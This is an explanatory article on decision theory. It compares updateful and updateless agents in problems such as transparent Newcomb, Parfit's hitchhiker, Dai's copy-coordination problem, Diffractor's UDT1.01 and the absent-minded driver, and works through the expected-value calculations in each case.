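| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take B only | take both | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010 |
| take B only | take B only | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000 |
| take both | take both | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 |
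| take both | take B only | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $10,010 |

The best policy is to leave the $1,000 if box B is full and to take it if box B is empty, so on seeing the million she takes only box B. MacDermott and colleagues give the same two figures for the agents they compare, $990,010 for the updateless and $11,000 for the updateful. (The sum they print for the second has $1,000,000 where it needs $1,001,000, and would come to $10,990.)

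If 10,000 agents of each kind play, about 100 of those who would take both boxes find box B full and get $1,001,000 each, while about 9,900 find it empty and get $1,000. Of those who would leave the $1,000, about 9,900 find box B full and get $1,000,000, while about 100 find it empty and get $1,000. Among agents who find box B full, the two-boxers get $1,000 more each, but across all agents the one-boxers get $979,010 more on average.

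Before the predictor made its forecast, either kind of updateful agent would have accepted a binding commitment to leave the $1,000. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent can do equally well without being offered a commitment, by acting as she would have wanted to commit to acting.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) generalizes this idea by describing an updateless version of every updateful theory. Followers of the updateless version make the choices that their past selves would have agreed to commit to, if those past selves had all the information available now. But a past self who knew that Omega's coin was going to land tails would never agree to pay. This definition therefore gives the updateless answer only if the past self knows the rules of the problem and not what the agent has since observed.

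### Why the predictor must forecast a response to one observation

In some statements of the transparent problem, including versions by the philosophers David Gauthier and Frank Arntzenius, the predictor fills box B if and only if it expects the agent to take one box, with no mention of what she sees. This can lead to a contradiction. Suppose her policy is to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. If the predictor expects one-boxing, it fills the box, she sees the million, and she takes both. If it expects two-boxing, it leaves the box empty, and she takes only the empty box. Both predictions turn out wrong, so no predictor can be 99% accurate about this agent.

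Another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, avoided the difficulty by stipulating that agents may not follow such policies. MacDermott and colleagues prefer to change what the predictor predicts, as Yudkowsky and Soares do. The predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing box B full, and uses only that forecast to decide whether to fill it. The contrary agent would take both boxes if she saw box B full, so the predictor usually leaves it empty, and she takes only that box and gets nothing. Her behaviour is odd, but the forecast was correct. The last row of the table shows her expected payoff, $10,010.

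More generally, they say, a prediction should depend on the agent's rule for responding to observations, not on the act she performs. If the forecast depends on the act and the act depends on seeing the result of the forecast, the arrows in the graph form a loop. Treating the arrows as mere correlations doesn't remove the loop. The contrary agent is also a counterexample to the claim that the box is full in 99% of cases where the agent takes one box and empty in 99% of cases where she takes two. Counterfactual mugging doesn't need this change, because Omega already predicts how the agent would respond to tails.

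The best policy depends on which observation the predictor asks about. Suppose that it filled box B only if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing box B *empty*. The best policy would then be to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. In the 1% of cases where the predictor got her wrong, an agent with this policy would see that box B is empty, leave the $1,000 and get nothing. This version is much closer to counterfactual mugging, because she gives up money when she can see that she gets nothing in return.

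### Parfit's hitchhiker

In an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver will rescue a traveller stranded in the desert only if she expects him to pay her $1,000 in the city. She has no way to make him pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that she can predict with 99% accuracy whether he will pay, and that being left in the desert is as bad for him as losing $1,000,000.

Once an updateful traveller is in the city, he compares losing $1,000 if he pays with losing nothing if he refuses, so he refuses. The driver usually predicts that he will refuse.

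```
Pays in the city:     0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000)  =  −$10,990
Refuses in the city:  0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0         =  −$990,000
```

An updateless traveller compares these two numbers and pays. Yudkowsky and Soares use the case to argue that FDT outperforms both causal and evidential decision theory. Followers of those two theories would refuse to pay once they were safe, so they are rarely rescued.

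Like Yudkowsky and Soares, the 2020 paper on decision-theoretic adversaries treats the hitchhiker and the transparent Newcomb problem as equivalent, and with these payoffs the match is exact. Adding $1,001,000 to each of the traveller's outcomes gives $1,000 for being left in the desert, $1,000,000 for being rescued and paying, and $1,001,000 for being rescued and not paying. Those are the payoffs for finding box B empty, taking only a full box B, and taking both boxes when B is full. Arriving in the city corresponds to seeing that box B is full. The expected values become $990,010 for paying and $11,000 for not paying.

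Paying is better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) has a similar rescue problem with much less accurate prediction. If the driver reads a refuser correctly 70% of the time, the paper gives the refuser's expected value as 0.7 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.3 × $0 = −$700,000. With the same driver, a traveller who would pay $1,000 has an expected value of 0.7 × (−$1,000) + 0.3 × (−$1,000,000) = −$300,700. He still has a 30% chance of the −$1,000,000 outcome, compared with 70% for the refuser.

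### What do TDT agents do in these problems?

Writers agree that a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. Daniel Hintze's thesis, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas* (2014), gives a formula for TDT in which the agent conditions on her sense data, so she no longer considers the heads case once she sees tails. The forum's page on *Timeless Decision Theory* also lists the mugging as a problem on which TDT fails. Yudkowsky seems to have recognised early on that updatelessness might add something, since he wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that Nesov and Dai might have solved one of TDT's open problems with their updateless theory.

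There is no such agreement about the hitchhiker and the transparent boxes. According to both the forum's page and Yudkowsky's post, TDT solves the hitchhiker. In the abstract of his paper from the following year, he claims that TDT agents take one box in Newcomb's problem, give the causal answer in Solomon's problem (which has the structure of the smoking lesion) and cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The paper is less helpful here because the agent sees nothing that depends on her choice in any of these examples.

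If TDT is the same as the updateful FDT that MacDermott and colleagues describe, its followers take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem and refuse to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker.

*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a LessWrong post, says that agents who follow TDT or related theories may well go on taking one box in Newcomb's problem when the boxes are transparent, even if Omega occasionally makes mistakes. The post credits this harder version to Gary Drescher and reports that Yudkowsky described it as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. It is hard to hold both views about TDT itself. If the two problems are equivalent, a TDT agent, who refuses to pay in the mugging, should take both boxes in Drescher's problem. The verdict is easier to accept for the related theories, which include UDT.

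A TDT agent arguably pays the driver because, standing in the city, he asks what would have happened if his computation had returned "refuse" and concludes that the driver would have left him behind. An agent who refuses would therefore never reach the city, whereas in counterfactual mugging an agent can refuse and keep her $100.

One objection is that the hitchhiker who pays has stopped updating. He knows he is in the city, and given that knowledge, paying costs him $1,000 and gains him nothing. If he may suppose that he is still in the desert, it seems the agent in the counterfactual mugging may also suppose that the coin landed heads, and then both of them pay.

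The objection fails if the agent reasons with Pearl's kind of counterfactual, in which only what depends on its output can vary. The traveller's arrival in the city depends on his output, but the coin toss does not, so a TDT agent can consistently pay the driver and refuse Omega. An agent that holds its observation fixed refuses both.

A fallible driver makes even the first kind of TDT agent hard to predict. Suppose the driver reads the traveller backwards 1% of the time, for reasons unrelated to him. In the city, he has to work out whether she read him correctly, and the answer depends on what he expects himself to do. If he starts out thinking he is equally likely to pay or refuse, his arrival makes it 99% likely that she read him correctly. He then gets the same figures as the updateless traveller, −$10,990 for paying and −$990,000 for refusing, so he pays.

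Now suppose he is certain he will refuse. Since he has arrived, he must conclude that the driver misread him. Holding that fixed, he reasons that if his output had been "pay", she would have misread that too and left him in the desert. Refusing therefore costs him nothing, so he refuses, as he expected. With these numbers, he pays only if he gives himself more than about a 1% chance of paying. The updateless traveller avoids this problem because he draws no conclusion about the driver from having arrived.

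### Does UDT dominate TDT?

Hintze's thesis ranks decision procedures by the problems on which they do well. One procedure dominates another if it does well on every problem where the other does well, and on at least one where the other does badly. He argues that TDT dominates both causal and evidential decision theory, and that UDT dominates TDT. His formula for UDT ranges over whole mappings from sense data to actions, so his claim about UDT concerns UDT 1.1.

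Hintze's argument that TDT agents do badly on counterfactual mugging depends on judging a decision procedure by its expected utility *before* the agent enters the problem. By that measure, UDT agents score $4,950 and TDT agents score $0.

The ranking depends mostly on this choice of measure. An agent who picks the policy with the highest ex ante value cannot be beaten on ex ante value, provided that everyone agrees on what depends on her policy and that the payoffs depend on nothing else about her. If we instead measure expected utility once the coin has landed tails, the ranking reverses, with $0 for the TDT agent and −$100 for the UDT agent. Before Omega tosses the coin, Hintze's result is a good reason to want to be a UDT agent. Defenders of updating deny that it is also a reason to pay afterwards.

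The proviso about payoffs also matters. The simplest example in the 2020 paper on adversaries is a "mind police" case, in which Omega destroys any agent it judges to be using some decision theory X. X could be any theory, so none can dominate the others unless we exclude problems like this.

*Problematic Problems for TDT* describes a subtler case. Omega simulates a TDT agent facing the two boxes, puts $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box, and then offers the same boxes to any agent. A TDT agent reasons that the simulation will choose as she does, so she takes only box B and gets $1,000,000. Box B already holds the million because of the simulated agent's choice, so a causal agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

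These cases also limit what one can claim for TDT against the older theories. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2023) treated a decision theory as an algorithm that takes a causal network of the problem and returns an action, and claimed that TDT "consistently wins" on Newcomblike problems. The claim holds only when the predictor responds to what the chooser herself would do. Omega's simulated agent breaks that condition because its choice is also the TDT agent's choice but has no connection with the causal agent's. UDT agents who recognise that the simulation would choose as they do also take one box, and they too end up $1,000 behind the causal agent.

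## Why was updateless decision theory changed from version 1.0 to 1.1?

A UDT 1.0 agent picks an output for her present observation without changing the rest of her policy. This did her no harm in the problems so far. Omega's prize depended only on what she would do on tails, and in the transparent Newcomb problem she should leave the $1,000 if she sees that box B is full, whatever she would do if it were empty. In February 2010 Dai published a problem in which the best response to one observation depends on her response to another, and he revised the theory because of it.

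### Two copies who must choose differently

Omega tells the agent that it has just copied her and assigned each copy a number, 1 or 2. Hers is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. If they choose different options, each gets $10. If they choose the same option, neither gets anything.

The agent's observation is her number. Two possible observations and two actions give four policies.

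| Policy | Copy 1 takes | Copy 2 takes | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | A | A | $0 |
| Always B | B | B | $0 |
| A on 1, B on 2 | A | B | $10 |
| B on 1, A on 2 | B | A | $10 |

A UDT 1.0 agent who receives the number 1 asks what would follow if her procedure returned A on 1, and what would follow if it returned B, rather than comparing these rows. The payoff also depends on copy 2's option, so she needs a view about S(2) in each case. Dai considered two views she might take.

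She might think that S(1) = A would mean S(2) = A, since both copies run the same program, and likewise that S(1) = B would mean S(2) = B. Both options would then look worthless to her, although the copies could easily have earned the money.

Or she might think that S(1) = A would mean S(2) = B, and that S(1) = B would mean S(2) = A. Both options then look worth $10, so she is indifferent and takes, say, A. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A, so the belief was false and they get nothing.

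Logical dependence doesn't help her because it only links events that depend on the same output. The twins in the prisoner's dilemma had the same information, so they ran the same program on the same input. S(1) and S(2) are outputs of the same program on different inputs, and someone who learns what a calculator displays for 123 × 456 learns nothing about what it displays for 789 × 12.

She could also treat copy 2's choice as uncertain. If she thinks copy 2 takes A with probability q, A is worth $10 × (1 − q) and B is worth $10 × q, so she takes A when q is below one half. Copy 2 makes the same calculation with her own probability for copy 1. If the agent's prior gives both copies the same probability of taking A, they make the same choice and get nothing, whatever that probability is. To succeed, she must already expect copies 1 and 2 to behave differently, and nothing in the problem indicates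 which of them will take A.

Dai had overlooked this because, in working through his own examples, he had often described the agent as finding the best function from inputs to outputs and then applying it to her input. His formal rule only looked for the best output for the input received, and he had assumed that following it would automatically produce the best function. He suspected that TDT had the same fault, but said he did not understand TDT well enough to be sure.

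A UDT 1.1 agent chooses a policy before she considers her number. She scores all four policies and finds two tied at $10. She breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the first in her list, and settles on "A on 1, B on 2". She then looks up her number, which is 1, and takes A. Copy 2 scores the same list and breaks the tie in the same way, so she settles on the same policy. Her number is 2, so she takes B. Each gets $10.

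The copies need to use the same tie-break as well as the same scores. If each tossed her own coin to choose between the two best policies, they would pick different policies half the time and would then choose the same option. Their expected payoff would be $5 each, the same as if they chose A or B at random.

Several readers told Dai that the problem was easy. One said he would match A with 1 and B with 2, and trust that his copy found the same pairing natural. Dai replied that he had never thought finding a way to win was hard, and had given one himself. He was asking whether an agent could win by considering logical correlation alone, because a designer needs one algorithm that works for every problem.

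The readers' solution also depends on the labels having a familiar order. McAllister asked what two agents with different source code should do if Omega labelled them ♠ and ♣. Neither would know how the other represents the symbols or which one the other puts first, so they could not count on breaking the tie the same way. Dai claimed only that his fix was straightforward for agents who share source code and preferences.

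### Is policy choice just a way of breaking ties?

Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong contributor, argued that UDT 1.0's difficulty with Dai's problem goes beyond the tie between the two best policies. He had complained that the FDT paper went back to UDT 1.0, and Demski had replied with something close to the view that UDT 1.1 only adds a shared tie-break. Slepnev answered that every decision theory needs a rule for ties. He then imagined a variant of Dai's problem in which both copies prefer one of the two good outcomes, so there is no tie. He held that a UDT 1.0 agent would still be stuck, because she has no obvious way to prove what her own choice would earn.

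He then offered a game with no tie and only one equilibrium, meaning only one set of choices from which no player can gain by changing her own choice alone. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. An experimenter tells each of them which button to press, and the two instructions may be the same or different. If both obey, both win $500. If only one obeys, both win $100. If neither obeys, they win nothing.

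A UDT 1.1 agent sees that "press whichever button I am told to press" is the only policy that earns $500 for certain. Slepnev's UDT 1.0 agent, when told to press button 1, instead looks for a proof of some statement such as "if everyone told to press button 1 does so, the payoff is $500". She can't find one, because Bob may have been told to press button 2, and she is not choosing the part of the policy that covers that instruction.

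Demski didn't see why the game needed UDT 1.1. He said obeying is better unless the agent thinks this makes the other player less likely to obey. Calculating the probabilities gives an even stronger case for his view. Suppose two fair coins decide the instructions, and the agent has been told to press button 1. Let p be the probability that her procedure would also obey "press 2" if it obeys "press 1", and let q be the probability that it would obey "press 2" if it disobeys "press 1". Both players hear "press 1" with probability 1/4, they hear different instructions with probability 1/2, and both hear "press 2" with probability 1/4.

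```
Obey "press 1":     ¼ × $500 + ½ × ($500p + $100(1 − p)) + ¼ × $500p  =  $175 + $325p
Disobey "press 1":  ¼ × $0   + ½ × $100q                 + ¼ × $500q  =  $175q
```

Obeying is never worse, and it is only equally good if p is 0 and q is 1, that is, if she is certain that her procedure obeys exactly one of the instructions.

So Slepnev and Demski were describing different agents. Slepnev's acts only on what it can prove about its exact payoff, while Demski's acts on probabilities. Slepnev said he preferred the setting with proofs because it separates what people know about the theories from what they hope the theories would do in a fuzzier setting. He accepted that the difference between UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 might blur once agents had probabilities, but thought nobody could tell until someone formalised mathematical intuition.

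Slepnev paired this with a game that has two equilibria. Alice and Bob again have two buttons each, but nobody gives them instructions. Each wins $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Slepnev said a UDT 1.0 agent succeeds here. Because nothing distinguishes Alice's observation from Bob's, she can prove that if all her instances press button 2, the payoff is $200. He concluded that the 2010 revision concerned how the agent handles observations. It lets her reach equilibria she could not reach before, and choosing among equilibria is a separate matter.

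Demski was less sure that the matching game is safe for UDT 1.0. The agent gets her $200 by assuming that the two players' choices are correlated, but UDT 1.0 doesn't guarantee that she will believe this. The assumption is secure if both players' observations are identical. If Alice knows that she is Alice, and her name counts as part of her observation, then her choice and Bob's are again two different entries in one policy.

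*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) gives an example of how this goes wrong. An experimenter offers an agent a red button and a green one, then erases her memory of the choice, tells her that this is the second time, and offers the buttons again. She gets $10 if she presses green both times, $5 if she presses red both times and nothing otherwise. She knows these payoffs throughout. If she thinks her other instance presses green with probability q, green is worth $10 × q and red is worth $5 × (1 − q), so she presses green only if q is above one third. An agent who expects her other instance to press red therefore presses red herself, and her expectation turns out to be correct. Demski and colleagues add that she would have pressed green every time if the two rounds had looked the same to her.

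In an example from the wiki article *updateless decision theory*, an experimenter tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers her $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what she would have said had the coin landed the other way, and gives her nothing if the two answers differ. The threshold is again one third: a UDT 1.0 agent does better asking for $20 only if the chance that her simulated self also asks for $20 is above that. If she expects her simulated self to ask for $10, she asks for $10, while a UDT 1.1 agent always takes the $20.

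These two examples partly support both Slepnev and Demski. Slepnev was right that the trouble starts when the agent's instances observe different things. But the red-button agent has reached a bad equilibrium, as Demski's account would predict. Her choice is the best reply to what her other instance does, and she cannot change both choices at once.

### McAllister's objection

McAllister doubted that Dai's problem showed a fault in UDT 1.0 at all. The theory leaves mathematical intuition unspecified, so a builder can supply one that wins. In McAllister's notation this is the function M, and he proposed one that is certain of the following:

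| If the procedure returns | M is certain that | Total for both copies |
|---|---|---|
| A on input 1 | copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B | $20 |
| B on input 1 | both take B | $0 |
| A on input 2 | both take A | $0 |
| B on input 2 | copy 1 takes A, copy 2 takes B | $20 |

An agent with these beliefs who uses only UDT 1.0 takes A if she is copy 1 and B if she is copy 2, so both copies get their money.

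Nesov called this cheating because McAllister had started from the right answer and chosen beliefs that led to it. He could have used the same method to "prove" that a UDT 1.0 agent makes the worst possible choice in any problem.

McAllister's reply was to look for conditions on M that don't mention the right answer. He proposed three:

- M is certain. For each input and output, it gives one history probability 1.
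- M is accurate. The agent receives the payoff she expected.
- M is accurate about alternatives. If someone reached into the program and forced a different output on one input, leaving the other alone, things would go as M had said.

There are sixteen ways to fill in M with certainty for this problem. McAllister checked them and found that only two meet the other two conditions, and both win. One is the M in the table, and the other is its mirror image, in which copy 1 takes B and copy 2 takes A.

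This answers the charge of cheating, but it doesn't generalise. The third condition makes the agent hold her other instance's actual choice fixed and give the best reply to it, so anything that passes the test is an equilibrium. In Dai's problem, every equilibrium without random choices gives each copy $10. With the red and green buttons, an M that is certain of red on both rounds also meets all three conditions, but it earns her only $5. McAllister did not expect such simple conditions to be enough in other games.

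Something has to select one of the two surviving sets of beliefs, and McAllister was willing to let the builder do it with an alphabetical rule. Nesov also objected to this, replying that mathematical intuition is supposed to be one general method for working out how programs run, and that nobody should fill in its answers separately for each game. Where a problem gives no grounds for a conclusion, he said, the method should return uncertainty. He allowed that even a slight lean one way might settle Dai's problem, though as the earlier sum shows, the lean has to treat the two numbers differently.

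The answer that Dai had given his other readers applies here too. McAllister's agent succeeds because of beliefs that favour one pairing of numbers and options over the other, and those beliefs don't come from logical correlation. To McAllister directly, Dai put a different question, which was whether the approach could handle agents who want different things. He offered this game, in which the first number is the agent's payoff and the second is the other player's:

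| | Other takes C | Other takes D |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes C | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Agent takes D | 5, 4 | 0, 0 |

The players are otherwise identical, and neither can randomise. Dai saw no principled way for them to decide who gets the 5. UDT 1.1 does not help, because it selects the best policy and the two players rank the policies differently. Slepnev proposed limiting decision theory to problems where all the players value outcomes alike, and leaving the rest to game theory. In those shared-value problems, each player can follow the simplest equilibrium that is best for everyone. Even then, a player who follows the best joint plan when the others have settled on something else may do worse than if she had gone along with them.

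### The price of comparing whole policies

An agent with two actions and 100 possible observations has 2¹⁰⁰ policies, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Scoring all of them at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. A UDT 1.0 agent in the same position scores only two actions when an observation arrives.

Sequences of observations make this worse. *UDT1.01* (Diffractor, 2024), a series of Alignment Forum posts by a pseudonymous writer, considers an agent who alternately receives observations and acts. Her action may depend on everything she has seen so far, so a policy must specify an action for each history of observations. With two possible observations and ten rounds, there are 1,023 histories at which she may have to act. With two possible actions at each, there are 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 9 × 10³⁰⁷.

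Clever search does not remove the difficulty in general. If predictors can respond to her whole policy, then for every policy there is a possible environment that rewards her for following exactly that policy and punishes every departure from it. She would learn nothing about which policy is good by scoring the others. Even describing such an environment takes a table with an entry for every policy. Diffractor blamed this for the slow progress on UDT in the decade after Dai's posts, and argued that researchers had to rule out most environments by assumption before they could get any further.

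For a related reason, Demski and colleagues prefer UDT 1.0 to UDT 1.1, despite the red and green button problem. They think it is not feasible to build a powerful agent that fixes all its responses in one computation, because a realistic agent has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation.

### When is it enough to choose one response at a time?

The cyclist at the crossing could choose for each colour separately because her expected payoff is the sum of a part for green and a part for red. If she rides on green with probability g and on red with probability r, her expected payoff is 6g − 20r. Changing g by a given amount always changes this total by the same amount, whatever r is. A function like this, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, is called affine.

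In Dai's problem, let a be the probability that copy 1 takes A and b the probability that copy 2 does. Each copy's expected payoff is 10a + 10b − 20ab. Because of the last term, raising a increases the payoff if b is below one half and decreases it if b is above one half, so an agent who doesn't know b doesn't know whether to raise or lower a.

Splitting up in this way is sufficient for local choice to work, but it isn't necessary. In Slepnev's obedience game, let x be 1 if the agent's policy obeys "press 1" and 0 if it does not, and let y be the same for "press 2". With the coin-toss instructions, the policy is worth 175x + 175y + 150xy. The entries interact here too, but obeying either instruction raises the policy's value whether or not the agent obeys the other, so an agent who chooses each entry while holding the other fixed still ends up with the best policy.

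Diffractor's simplifying assumption, called local affineness, is that after every history, the chance of each possible next observation is an affine function of the agent's action probabilities at all the histories. One can then work out how much a choice in one situation affects what happens in another without knowing the rest of the policy. For ten rounds with two possible actions and two possible observations each, describing a locally affine environment takes about four million numbers, compared with more than 10³⁰⁰ for an unrestricted environment.

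This makes the problem much smaller, but it does not make UDT 1.0 safe. Diffractor shows why with the "Surprise Game". An agent can take a sure payoff of 0.5 or fight a monster. She gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared, and the chance that it is prepared equals the probability p that she fights. Every observation's probability varies in a straight line with her choices. Her expected payoff doesn't:

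```
(1 − p) × 0.5  +  p × (1 − p)  =  0.5 + 0.5p − p²
```

Expected utility is greatest at p = ¼, where it is 9/16, compared with 0.5 for never fighting and 0 for always fighting. A UDT 1.0 agent can be sure of finding the best policy only if expected utility is also affine.

In Diffractor's UDT 1.01, the agent starts from her best guess about her own policy and asks which action in her current situation would raise expected utility most if she took it slightly more often. She then takes that action. In the Surprise Game, she fights if she thinks her probability of fighting is below ¼ and plays safe if she thinks it is above ¼. If her beliefs about herself are reasonably accurate, they settle near ¼, and she fights about a quarter of the time without randomizing.

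This procedure finds a local maximum, which may not be the highest. With the red and green buttons, an agent who starts out thinking that her other instance presses green less than a third of the time moves further towards red. In Dai's problem, if an agent thinks each copy is equally likely to take A or B, the slope is zero, so neither option improves matters and she is back at the tie that UDT 1.0 could not resolve. Diffractor openly accepted such losses in exchange for an algorithm that might one day run, and hoped that real problems have so many dimensions that the procedure seldom gets badly stuck.

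The fourth post, *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, further reduces how much an agent must keep track of. She needs only a rough estimate of how much a habit adds to her expected utility overall, not exact knowledge of which situations it helps in. Similarly, someone may judge that keeping secrets is worthwhile without listing the occasions on which it will be. The agent then needs on the order of 2,000 numbers for the ten-round case instead of four million, although the total still grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

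The same post explains whose estimates she should use, since her beliefs change as she thinks and her earlier and later selves may disagree. For effects on her own future, she uses her present beliefs. For effects on possibilities that she now knows did not happen, such as the heads case in counterfactual mugging, she uses the beliefs of her most recent self who did not yet know the outcome. She uses that self's beliefs because an earlier self could always have waited to learn more before committing, and a later one could no longer have made the commitment.

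Diffractor planned ten posts in the series and promised the full algorithm in the eighth, but the forum's index listed only five in December 2025. The last of these, *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, tries to get the beliefs the method needs from a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims by running a simulated betting market. The market works because its traders have limited money. If the agent can ask about exponentially many situations, the algorithm has to track what the traders would have spent on every possible question, which again takes an unrealistic amount of computing.

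### Would a UDT 1.0 agent want to become a UDT 1.1 agent?

An agent who knew she was liable to press the red button would have a reason to modify herself. Demski and colleagues studied the conditions under which an agent has no such reason. They define a self-modifying action as one that fixes in advance how the agent will respond to some other observation. They also assume that the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend on how an agent behaves, not on whether she modified herself to behave that way.

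In a fair problem, any policy that includes self-modification has the same value as some policy without it, because the two produce the same outward behaviour. A UDT 1.1 agent has already compared every policy, so she can't gain by rewriting herself.

A UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify herself if she also satisfies an assumption that Demski and colleagues call Policy Coordination. If some policy is at least as good overall as her actual one, she must also judge each of its actions, taken singly, to be at least as good as the action she would take. The pessimist at the red button violates this assumption. "Always green" is the better policy, but she thinks pressing green on this round alone is worse than pressing red. Demski and colleagues admit that Policy Coordination comes close to assuming the conclusion, since it amounts to a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the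 agent believes her own decisions are good.

They therefore proved a third theorem from narrower assumptions. The agent now knows only that her later choices will follow the UDT 1.0 rule, not what they will be. The proof still needs her to expect the best choices of her other instances to fit with her own, and it restricts each self-modification to a single response. It also assumes Faith in Joint Argmax, which requires her to know how valuable the best option will be before she has worked out which option it is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you choose it.

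A follow-up paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens that last assumption. According to its abstract, the agent's estimate may now fall short, provided the average shortfall shrinks to zero as she keeps learning. The result is about an agent with a coherent prior who has no strict preference for rewriting herself. It does not give her the shared expectations she would need to press green, or to take A when her copy takes B.

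## What does the absent-minded driver show about choosing acts and choosing policies?

UDT 1.0 failed where UDT 1.1 succeeded because Dai's two copies saw different numbers. The absent-minded driver also acts more than once, but he sees the same thing each time. His problem requires only a bad memory, with no predictor or copying. Economists were arguing about it more than a decade before Dai brought it to LessWrong.

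*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. The second takes him home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this in the bar.

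### The plan he makes in the bar

If the driver can only choose between "exit" and "drive on", he can't get home, because he will do the same thing at both exits. Always exiting is worth 0 and always driving on is worth 1, so he plans to drive on.

The driver does better by choosing at random. Suppose he uses a random device at each exit and drives on with probability p.

```
Leaves at the first exit:   probability 1 − p       worth 0
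Leaves at the second exit:  probability p(1 − p)    worth 4
Passes both:                probability p²          worth 1

Expected value  =  4p(1 − p) + p²  =  4p − 3p²
```

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. The best plan is therefore to drive on with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an ex ante value of 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 5/4.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a 1957 result by John Isbell, that an agent who maximises expected utility can gain by randomising only if she can make the same observation twice on one path, a condition they call absentmindedness. Without it, her expected payoff is an affine function of the probabilities in any one response when the others are held fixed, so some definite action is always at least as good as any mixture. The driver's payoff contains p² because he uses the same response twice.

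### Second thoughts at the exit

When the driver reaches an exit, he learns nothing about how the trip will go, because he was certain in the bar that he would reach one. But the exits look the same, so he may wonder which one he is at. The probability he gives to being at each exit is a self-locating credence.

If he makes the trip 900 times with p = 2/3, he reaches the first exit 900 times and the second exit 600 times. The first exit accounts for 900 of the 1,500 times he sees an exit, so when he sees one, a natural credence that it is the first is 3/5.

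The driver then reconsiders p. If he is at the first exit, p applies at both exits, so he expects 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, he expects 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p.

```
3/5 × (4p − 3p²)  +  2/5 × (4 − 3p)
```

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5, while keeping to p = 2/3 gives 8/5. So he wants to abandon the plan he made in the bar, although his preferences haven't changed and he has seen only what he expected to see. If he switches at every exit he reaches, the new plan has an ex ante value of 1, the same as always driving on.

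His mistake was to work out the credence of 3/5 by assuming that he would have used p = 2/3 at the first exit. If he is at the second exit now, he went through the same reasoning at the first one and switched to 1/3 there too. With p = 1/3, his credence that he is at the first exit should be 3/4, which makes the best p 1/2. That changes the credence again, and the best p becomes 5/12, then 11/24, and so on. The sequence converges to 4/9, where the credence is 9/13 and the best p is again 4/9. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the only time-consistent plan. Its ex ante value is 32/27, or about 1.19, so it is still worse than the plan he made at the bar.

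The remaining loss comes from counting one effect twice. Driving on at the first exit replaces a payoff of 0 with a continuation worth 4 − 3p. Driving on at the second exit replaces a payoff of 4 with 1, a loss of 3, and he reaches that exit with probability p. The two effects add up to (4 − 3p) − 3p = 4 − 6p, the slope of the ex ante curve. When the replanning driver imagines that he is at the first exit, he counts both effects, because he takes himself to be choosing for the rest of the trip. When he imagines that he is at the second, he counts the expected loss of 3p from the second exit again. His total is 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9.

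### Controlling only the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) denied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there was any paradox. In their analysis, the driver decides only what he does at the exit in front of him, but he knows that he will reason the same way at the other exit. A plan is acceptable if he has no reason to depart from it at one exit while keeping to it at the other.

Let q be the probability of driving on at each exit under the driver's plan, and let p be the probability of driving on that he is considering for this exit alone. His credence that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + q).

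```
[ p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p) ] / (1 + q)  =  [ 4p + 4q − 6pq ] / (1 + q)
```

The slope with respect to p is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). If q is below 2/3, he should drive on for certain, and if q is above 2/3, he should exit for certain, so he would abandon either plan. At q = 2/3 the slope is zero and he has no reason to change. This driver counts the loss from driving past the second exit only once, because he leaves it out when he imagines that he is at the first.

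Piccione and Rubinstein had discussed the same idea in their own paper, calling it the modified multiself approach because it treats the driver at each exit as a separate self. They proved that a plan with the highest ex ante value passes this test in any decision problem. Aumann and colleagues held that this approach was the only correct way to analyse the driver's choice.

The test has weaknesses as a guide to action. At q = 2/3 every value of p gives 8/5, including exiting for certain, so a driver at an exit has no reason to prefer 2/3 to any other value. The argument also depends on the driver being certain that he will choose 2/3, and Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, asked how he could be certain of this if he is indifferent between all his options. If he is unsure, either exiting for certain or continuing for certain will usually look best.

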